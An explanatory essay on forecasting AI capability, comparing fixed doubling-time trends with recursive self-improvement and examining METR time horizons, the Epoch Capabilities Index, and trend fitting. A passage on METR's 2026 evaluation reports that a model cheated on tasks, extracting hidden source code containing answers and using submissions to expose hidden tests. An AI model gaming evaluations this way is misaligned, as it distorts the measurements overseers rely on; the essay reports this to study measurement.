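# Forecasting AI Capability: Fixed Doubling Times and Recursive Self-Improvement

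## Two models of AI progress

There are two broad models for forecasting AI capability from past progress. The fixed-doubling model takes a measure of capability that has doubled at regular intervals and assumes that it will keep doing so. The recursive self-improvement model includes the effect of using AI as a tool for AI research. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces better AI sooner, so the interval between doublings may shrink. Both models can fit the same past progress and still give very different forecasts, because they differ in their assumptions about who or what does the research and how much harder it gets.

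### Growth at a fixed doubling time

Let C0 be the level of some capability today and T its doubling time, the time the level takes to double. After a further time t the level is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(t/T)

When t equals T the exponent is 1 and the level has doubled; at 2T it has quadrupled. Here is the formula with a doubling time of two years and a starting level of 1:

| Years elapsed | Level C | Rise in C since the row above | log10 of C | Rise in log10 since the row above |
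|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

On an ordinary chart, the levels form a curve that bends upwards, since each rise is twice the last. Their base-10 logarithms rise by 0.30 with each doubling, so the same points lie on a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic. The line's equation is log C(t) = log C0 + (t/T) × log 2, and its slope is (log 2)/T. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and a changing doubling time makes it bend.

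Moore's law is the familiar example of a fixed doubling time. It is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and people often apply it loosely to computing power in general. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) put the doubling time of computing power at 1.5 years and the age of the trend at 50 years. The half-year difference matters over that period, because computing power grows about 34 million-fold if it doubles every two years and about 11 billion-fold if it doubles every 1.5 years.

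Time is the only variable on the right-hand side of the formula. T combines the effects of the engineers, their budgets and their tools. This makes the model easy to use, because a forecaster can extend the trend without understanding why it holds, but the model gives no warning when the causes change. Such changes have happened in economic growth. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the whole human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The early figures are rough reconstructions from population, but even with excellent data, a forecaster in 1700 would have fitted a doubling time of several centuries and badly underestimated growth over the next three hundred years.

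### Machines that design better machines

The second model goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a sufficiently good machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". He gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose a machine far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine can design better machines than people could. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

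An intelligence explosion requires the first machine that surpasses its maker to build a more intelligent machine, which builds a still more intelligent one, and so on. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that for this to continue, each gain in intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the crucial assumption. It could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if being more intelligent does not make a system a much better designer, or if returns diminish.

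His example of diminishing returns is a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The compounded total never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. If every generation managed the full 10%, the forty-ninth would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Good's premise, that a machine can design a better one, is true in both cases. So Good's argument shows that a feedback loop could exist, but not whether the total gain would be large or how long each generation would take.

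AI researchers are divided on the argument for recursive self-improvement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked about 300 of them how likely a version of this argument was to be broadly correct. In that version, the feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent chose "41–60%", as in earlier rounds going back to 2016.

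Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the loop in which AI contributes to the research that produces more capable AI, whether people still do most of the work or none of it. Some writers reserve the term for a system that rewrites itself unaided. The wider definition used here follows the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which also includes AI that builds an entirely new system and loops whose gains soon die out. By this definition, RSI has already begun in a small way. Ord's examples include AI that found a more efficient method of multiplying matrices and AI that helps write the code for its successors. It is therefore much easier to establish that RSI exists than to determine whether it is strong enough to change the doubling time.

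### Yudkowsky's thought experiment

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined the two models in a few lines of his essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He began with a fixed doubling time of two years for computing speed and asked what happens once computer-based AIs do the research. Ord and Chalmers both trace the idea to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who published a version in 1985.

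Yudkowsky restated the law as "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work", where subjective means as the researchers would experience it. For human researchers, two years of work take two calendar years. If the researchers are programs, faster computers make them think faster, so they finish two years of work in less calendar time. Under this version of the law, the first doubling after AIs reach human level takes 24 months. The AIs then run at twice the speed, so the second takes 12.

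| Doubling | Speed of the AI researchers | Calendar months it takes | Total months so far | Total months at a fixed 24 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 2× | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| 3rd | 4× | 6 | 42 | 72 |
| 4th | 8× | 3 | 45 | 96 |
| 5th | 16× | 1.5 | 46.5 | 120 |
| 10th | 512× | 0.05 | 47.95 | 240 |

The total never passes 48 months. Let S be the sum of all the intervals. Each interval is half as long as the one before it, so those after the first add up to S/2. Therefore S = 24 + S/2, which gives S = 48. Infinitely many doublings fit into these four years, so the model has a finite-time singularity, a point where a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The model has to stop being accurate by that date, and how much progress would have sped up by then is an open question.

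The first doubling takes 24 months in both models, but they reach the tenth sixteen years apart. Hutter remarks that if the argument is valid, Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

However, this model depends on several assumptions. One is that computing speed will still be doubling when the AIs take over. Eugene Leitl (1996) denied that it was still doubling even then, writing on a mailing list that computers were "in the saturation zone already". That was premature, since Hutter wrote in 2012 that the doubling was continuing, but physics must eventually limit it. Chalmers and Hutter both accept this, but reply that existing machines are so far from the limit that an explosion could go a long way before reaching it.

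The AIs must also do all the research, and everything the research depends on must speed up with them. It is hard to believe that chip production would, because a designer who thinks sixteen times faster still has to wait for the factory. Ord lists the time it takes to produce a new generation of chips among the obstacles. In the table, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, and somebody would have to design, make and install the new chips in that time.

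Another assumption is that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the one before. The history of Moore's law counts against this. As Ord notes, keeping the law going has required growing amounts of labour and capital. Engineers also had better computers every year, so the original two years never represented a fixed amount of effort with fixed tools. Replacing "every two years" with "every two years of work" ignores both changes.

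Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky's essay, which had forecast a singularity by 2021, was marked "obsolete" by 2010, and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed its reasoning from hardware trends. Yudkowsky later wrote that the singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". He kept Good's idea of minds that design better minds, which doesn't depend on clock speeds. Chalmers treats an explosion in computing speed and an explosion in intelligence as logically independent, so either could happen without the other.

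### Why a steady trend does not rule out feedback

The assumption about work per doubling contributes more than any other to the difference between the two models. If each doubling needs more work than the last and the rest of the thought experiment stays the same, the AIs still double in speed each time. Each calendar interval therefore equals the previous one multiplied by the factor by which work grew, divided by two.

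| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Calendar months for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 24, 12, 6, 3 | Singularity after 4 years |
| 1.5 times | 24, 18, 13.5, 10.1 | Singularity after 8 years |
| 2 times | 24, 24, 24, 24 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times | 24, 36, 54, 81 | Growth slows down |

In the third row, AI does all of the research, and every improvement feeds back into the next. The chart is still a straight line because rising difficulty exactly cancels the rising speed. Someone who saw only the line might well conclude that there was no feedback.

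An exact cancellation would be a coincidence. Economists call it a knife-edge, because the growth equation gives a steady exponential at only one value of its exponent. But over a few years of noisy data, a loop with an exponent near that value would look like steady exponential growth.

Growing inputs are the more ordinary explanation. Suppose again that each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, but that humans do all the research and their number doubles every two years. The doubling time stays at 24 months and the line is just as straight. Ord describes a model of this kind by the economist Charles Jones, in which new ideas get harder to find and a fixed number of researchers could not sustain even exponential growth. Technology keeps growing exponentially because the population does. If hiring stopped, the line would start to flatten, whereas it would stay straight if AIs did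 the research and their speed kept doubling.

Computer chess is a real example of a steady trend sustained by growing inputs. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes how the best programs' Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. The post uses this to cast doubt on Good's intelligence explosion, because a feedback loop would have little progress to build on if exponentially growing inputs produced only linear gains. But Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of games, or odds of roughly 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. The programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grew exponentially over the same decades, and their progress looks linear partly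 because of the scale.

RSI could also change the doubling time just once. Ord gives the example of AI that makes all progress ten times faster without altering the shape of the curve. A doubling time of 24 months would become 2.4 months and stay there. The line on the chart would bend once and then run straight again, with each year bringing ten years of progress at the old rate.

### The order of a forecast

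A forecaster who wants to compare the two models has to settle several things, and each depends on the ones before.

1. Choose a measure of capability on which a doubling means something. As the chess ratings show, the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale.
2. Fit a doubling time to past results, and check that it really has been constant.
3. Place human experts on the same scale, so that "as good as a skilled researcher" becomes a number.
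4. Extend the line to that number and read off a date. This is the complete fixed-doubling forecast.
5. Add the loop, with an equation in which the rate of progress depends on the level AI has already reached.
6. Estimate how much progress a given amount of extra research buys, since this decides between the rows of the table above.
7. Allow for the parts of the work that AI cannot do or cannot hurry, such as building chip factories.
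8. Look in current data for signs that the doubling time is shrinking, and for evidence that AI, as opposed to more money or more people, is the cause.
9. Turn what is left into a range of dates.

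## Choosing a measure of capability that can double

Saying that one AI is twice as capable as another means nothing without a scale for capability. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions on a test correctly and its successor answers 90%. The share of right answers has risen by an eighth, the share of wrong answers has halved, and the odds of a right answer have risen from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25.

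The shape of the trend also depends on the scale, as it did with the chess ratings. If a quantity doubles every year, its square doubles every six months and its square root every two years, while its logarithm rises in a straight line and has no fixed doubling time. Changing the unit, such as from minutes to hours, leaves the doubling time the same. Two forecasters who use different scales may quote different doubling times yet agree about everything that will happen, because the choice of scale doesn't change the date on which an AI first does a particular thing.

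Most AI benchmarks report a percentage, which cannot double once it has passed 50%. When scores approach 100%, researchers switch to a harder benchmark whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a chart of steep, separate curves that nobody can join into one long trend. A forecaster needs a scale that covers both weak and strong models, preferably with a true zero so that "twice as much" is meaningful. The time a person needs to complete a task has both properties.

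### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, bases its time horizon measure on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

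The researchers first timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and whose attempts totaled 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the lengths in that version are expert estimates.

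Next they ran each AI about eight times on every task and marked each run as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what a skilled person achieves. They then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, to the passes and fails:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are the two numbers that the fit has to find for each AI. The formula is easier to read as odds:

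p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer.

If an AI passes 80% of its runs on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks, a curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 goes through all three results. Real data are noisier, so the regression finds the curve that fits them best.

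| Length of task for a skilled person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

On the invented curve, the 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is half an hour. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is always h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that real 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. Both horizons doubled at almost the same rate, so the choice between them affects the level of a forecast much more than its slope. The 99% horizon on the invented curve is only 73 seconds. METR does not report real 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

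A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the AI can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AIs are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

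### Marcus's objection to human time

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks but call the vertical axis of its chart arbitrary. They argue that the time a person needs for a task depends on too many things that have little to do with its difficulty. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes longer if the passage is longer. Songwriting is hard to place on the scale because Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade. METR's chart put GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at four minutes, but Marcus and Davis say one could probably assemble two reasonable sets of tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on each.

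METR concedes part of this, saying that a horizon applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A finding by Kwa and colleagues supports the measure: the logarithm of the time people took on a task accounted for 83% of the variation in the AIs' average success rates across tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord treats the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real, even though some tasks are quick for people and hard for AI, or the reverse.

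Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon because choosing easier tasks, as in the example of the two task sets, would raise all the models' horizons together. The doubling time would stay the same even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, but only if the error were the same factor for short and long horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian tested that condition by refitting METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, letting a task's difficulty for AI follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line in log human time. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the AIs than a two-minute one. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

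Marcus and Davis's example of GPT-4's four minutes is a good one because it lies in the flat stretch, where a modest change in the AI's ability or in the mix of tasks moves the 50% point a long way. Their conclusion that the axis makes no sense goes too far for software, where human time predicts success well overall, but it is more persuasive in other domains. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to use the method on video understanding, where human time had little relation to AI success, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economic tasks.

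### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, doesn't use data on how long tasks take humans. Like METR's method, it uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods for comparing students by which questions they get right. Nguyen and Fithian explain that because Epoch doesn't tie the score to anything outside the tests, it can combine many benchmarks, but the resulting number is harder to interpret.

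A basic model of this kind gives each AI an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that the expected score depends on the gap between them through the same S-shaped curve, σ(ability − difficulty). Nobody knows either set of numbers in advance. The fit looks for the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce all the scores. Here is an invented case with two benchmarks:

| Model | Ability | Score on an easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Score on a hard benchmark (difficulty 3) |
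|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| B | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| C | 5 | 99% | 88% |

Model B is two units better than A, and C is two units better than B. On the easy benchmark, C scores only four percentage points higher than B, because B is already close to the maximum. The hard benchmark shows the full improvement. Since B has a useful score on both benchmarks, it links them, and a later model tested only on the hard one can still be placed on the same scale as A.

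Each two-unit gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, about 7.4, on either benchmark. The scale is therefore logarithmic, like a chess rating, and steady exponential growth in the odds appears on the ECI as a straight line. An upward bend would mean that the doubling time of the odds was shrinking. The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, since adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. A model that scores 150 is therefore not 20% more capable than one that scores 125, and asking when the index will double makes no sense.

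### Converting index points into doublings

To get a doubling time from the ECI, a forecaster has to link it to a quantity that can double, such as the time horizon, using models measured on both. For example, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and METR's January 2026 table lists their 50% time horizons as 3.5 and 214 minutes.

1. The horizon grew by a factor of 214 / 3.5, or about 61.
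2. That is log2(61), or 5.9 doublings.
3. The index rose by 150 − 125.8 = 24.2 points.
4. One doubling of the horizon therefore corresponds to 24.2 / 5.9, or about 4.1 points.

Epoch estimated that the best score has recently grown by about 15 points a year. At 4.1 points per doubling, that is 3.7 doublings a year, or one about every 100 days. Epoch's later estimate of 14 points a year gives a doubling time of 106 days.

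This calculation uses only two models, and a straight line fits any two points exactly, so it can't show whether the relationship is linear. The result also depends on which tasks METR used. On METR's original, smaller task suite, GPT-4's horizon was about 5 minutes and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. With those horizons and the same ECI scores, the calculation gives 5.1 ECI points per doubling and a doubling time of 123 days.

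Nguyen and Fithian's results are more encouraging than GPT-4's position in the flat stretch might suggest. They found that METR's published horizons, on a logarithmic scale, almost coincide with plain ability scores from their own model. METR's numbers and the ECI may therefore measure much the same thing, in which case a straight conversion between them is reasonable. The link from either number to actual hours of human work is weaker.

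That matters most when people use the conversion to go beyond what METR has measured. An ECI score of 165, for example, would convert to a horizon of about 46 hours. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated this way greatly overstate the length of real research task that an AI can manage.

### "Over 1000 times as capable"

A prediction about capability can go wrong when it leaves out the scale of measurement, as an example from a group of ecological economists shows. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write that within six years AI systems will be "over 1000 times as capable as they are today". Their multiplication is right, since a doubling time of seven months gives 72 / 7 = 10.3 doublings in six years, and 2^10.3 is about 1,250.

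They multiplied METR's 80% time horizon. Their trend implies that AIs will complete tasks over 1,000 times as long with the same 80% reliability. For the invented AI in the first table, that means going from half an hour to about 620 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work. On the ECI, the same forecast is a rise of about 42 points, from 150 to 192 if GPT-5 is the starting point. The second score is 28% higher than the first, so saying that AI would become 28% more capable is as justified as saying it would become over 1,000 times as capable.

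The multiplier also depends heavily on the doubling time. With the four-month doubling time that METR has reported for more recent models, the multiplier over six years would be about 260,000. O'Neill and colleagues add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Their claim would have been clearer if they had written that AI will complete tasks of some stated length by 2032, and it could then be checked using tasks of that length.

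### When the tasks run out

METR doesn't have enough long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. Its enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the longest take about 30 hours. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A 50% horizon is the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to one half, so METR needs both shorter and longer tasks to locate it. Suppose one AI has a true horizon of 60 hours and another has 120, both with β = 1. On 16-hour tasks, the formula predicts success rates of 79% and 88%. If all 31 of METR's longest tasks were 16 hours long, the second AI would pass only about three more of them than the first, and those three tasks would be the only evidence that the horizon had doubled. Running the AIs more times on each task adds limited information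 because an AI usually gets the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an AI either passed all its runs on a task or failed them all.

With so few informative tasks, how evaluators treat a handful of runs can determine the result. This happened when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the results of treating them differently.

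| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest. At 100 days per doubling, the choice of scoring rule makes a difference of 15 months of progress. Each way of treating the runs in which the AI cheated has some merit. Cheating doesn't show whether an AI can do the task, and discarding those runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. METR does not regard any of the figures as robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but a result interpreted in light of the trend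 can't also be used to test the trend.

Even with more and longer tasks, a time horizon would not specify how much computation the AI may use. In a survey of possible measures for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the AIs it tested succeeded so often without a cap on how much text they could process that it could not calculate a horizon.

In July 2026 METR (2026) proposed an alternative, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an AI would make the same improvement to a piece of software. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. An AI that found a 1.2% gain for $3,000 would therefore have an expenditure horizon of $3,000, because people would need the same budget to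 achieve that gain. In six runs, METR's estimates of the horizon ranged from zero to $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured them again.

The expenditure horizon is measured in dollars, which can double, and it takes into account the size of an improvement, whereas the time horizon records only a pass or a fail. But the early models have an expenditure horizon of zero, and doubling zero gives zero, so they can't contribute to a trend. The expenditure horizon is also undefined once AI is better value than people at every budget, which is the situation forecasters of self-improvement care about most. Cunningham notes that one could then still compare what people and AIs each spend to reach a fixed score.

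METR updated the time horizon in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

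Longer tasks extend the scale, but a doubling at the top may not mean the same as a doubling lower down. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could become flat or steep again beyond the present range. If 300-hour tasks prove hardly more difficult for AI than 30-hour ones, an AI improving at its usual pace would double its horizon several times in a few months, and the chart would look as though recursive self-improvement had begun. Scores that do not use human time, such as the ECI, offer a partial check, because they should continue in a straight line if the apparent acceleration comes only from the horizon scale.

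## Fitting a doubling time and checking that it is constant

To find a doubling time, a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons:

log2 h = a + b × d

where h is an AI's 50% time horizon and d is its release date, counted in days from any fixed day. Linear regression picks the a and b that make the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. Because the logarithm has base 2, a rise of one unit is one doubling. That makes b the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is 1/b.

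| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
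| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

The values up to GPT-5 are from METR's January 2026 release. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the Opus 4.5 figures from METR's current data file, and Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview has only a lower bound, so it can't go into the regression. For the other eight models, b is 0.0079, or one doubling every 126 days. Dror Poleg reports, from a later results file, that METR's own fit to models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days.

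### The doubling time depends on the window

METR's published doubling times range from three months to seven, mainly because they cover different periods.

| Fit | Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 166–240 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019–2025 | 196 days | – | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9 times |
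| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | – | 17 times |

Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval around 207 days with a bootstrap. They drew 10,000 random resamples of their task families, tasks and runs, refitted the line to each, and took the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows how much the past slope depends on which tasks happened to be sampled. It doesn't account for a future change in the trend, so it is too narrow to use as a forecast range.

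Some of the difference between the fits comes from which tasks were used. On METR's old suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new suite lowered the scores of early models (the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%) and raised those of later ones (GPT-5 rose by 55%), which made the fitted line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Still, growth since 2024 is faster than the long-run trend on both suites.

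The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, can't explain much of the trend's apparent speed-up. The best models did cross that stretch between 2023 and early 2025, just when the speed-up appears, but the same bend shows up in Nguyen and Fithian's plain ability scores, which almost coincide with METR's published horizons.

### The correction of March 2026

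On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted each AI's success curve. The software had been subtracting a penalty that grew with β², the square of the curve's steepness, which made every curve a little too shallow (METR, 2026). For a strong AI, most of the tasks are on the easy side of the 50% point. A shallower curve fitted to those successes reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon is too long. For a weak AI, most of the tasks are on the hard side, and the same error makes the horizon too short.

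The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6 went from about 14.5 hours to 12, and Opus 4.5 from 5.3 to 4.9. The mistake had slightly exaggerated the growth rate, since 20% is a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at 89 days per doubling. The mistake affected the 80% horizons of earlier models more.

### Back-testing the seven-month trend

Enough time has passed to compare Kwa and colleagues' 207-day doubling time with later progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and 346 days later Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

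1. At 207 days per doubling, 346 days is 1.67 doublings.
2. The predicted horizon is 60 × 2^1.67 = 191 minutes, or about 3.2 hours.
3. METR measured about 12 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 97 days.

The measured horizon was nearly four times the predicted 3.2 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, is above the prediction. But the interval is wide, so the implied doubling time for the year could be anywhere from 57 to 149 days.

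The 12-hour figure is also sensitive to small choices. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which was then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. Without the tasks that METR has made public, the horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance had improved. Failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve, which moved its 50% point to a longer task length.

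The recorded task lengths are another weakness. METR has human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and its estimates are typically within a factor of four of the true length. Because the recorded lengths are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates. METR's rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks only. These figures are still well above the prediction.

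A more serious objection is that the prediction and the result come from different sets of tasks. Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend to the old suite, and METR tested Opus 4.6 on the new one. The last model that allows a fair comparison on the old suite is Opus 4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes on that suite, so the 207-day trend predicts 2.3 hours for November 2025. METR measured 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5, with an interval of 1.8 to 21 hours. The measured value is about twice the prediction, but the prediction is inside the interval. So the evidence that the 207-day trend was too slow is good but not overwhelming, and most of it comes from the new tasks.

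Kwa and colleagues had suspected that the trend might have been faster since 2024, and they noted that o3 was significantly above their line. Their fits to 2024 models alone gave doubling times of 143 days on one set of tasks and about three months on another, but they had little confidence in fits to such a short period. From the same 60-minute start, those doubling times predict about 5 and 14 hours for Opus 4.6, both more accurate than the prediction from the headline figure.

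### Four curves through the same points

If a trend was too slow in the past, growth might have changed speed once, or it might be speeding up continuously. It might even be about to level off, because the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential.

One can compare these possibilities by fitting a curve of each kind to the same ten models: the eight in the regression above, plus GPT-2 at 2 seconds in 2019 and GPT-3.5 at about 30 seconds in 2022. METR tested the two oldest models only on the old suite, and its own full series mixes the suites in the same way. The superexponential here is a quadratic, log2 h = a + b × d + c × d², whose doubling time shrinks smoothly when c is positive.

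| Curve | What the fit gives | Typical error | k | AIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | Doubling every 177 days | 2.2 times | 3 | 8.9 | 12.9 |
| Two exponentials with a break | 247 days until May 2024, then 94 | 1.3 times | 5 | −7.4 | 7.6 |
| Superexponential | 162 days in March 2023, shrinking to 103 by February 2026 | 1.5 times | 4 | −1.7 | 6.3 |
| Logistic | No levelling off; same as one exponential | 2.2 times | 4 | 10.9 | 18.9 |

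A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always pass closer to the points, so the errors alone can't settle the matter. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) charges for each number:

AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2k

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of fitted values, including the amount of scatter. A lower AIC is better. For the curve with a break, k counts the two slopes, the starting level, the date of the break and the scatter. For small samples, statisticians use a stricter version, AICc, which adds 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1). With ten models, this adds 4 for one exponential, 8 for the superexponential and 15 for the curve with a break.

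Both criteria reject the single exponential, but the break wins under AIC and the superexponential wins narrowly under AICc. The result also depends heavily on Opus 4.6. If its true horizon is 5 hours, the break's lead under AIC shrinks from 5.7 to 1.8. Ten noisy points are not enough to tell whether the growth rate changed once or continuously.

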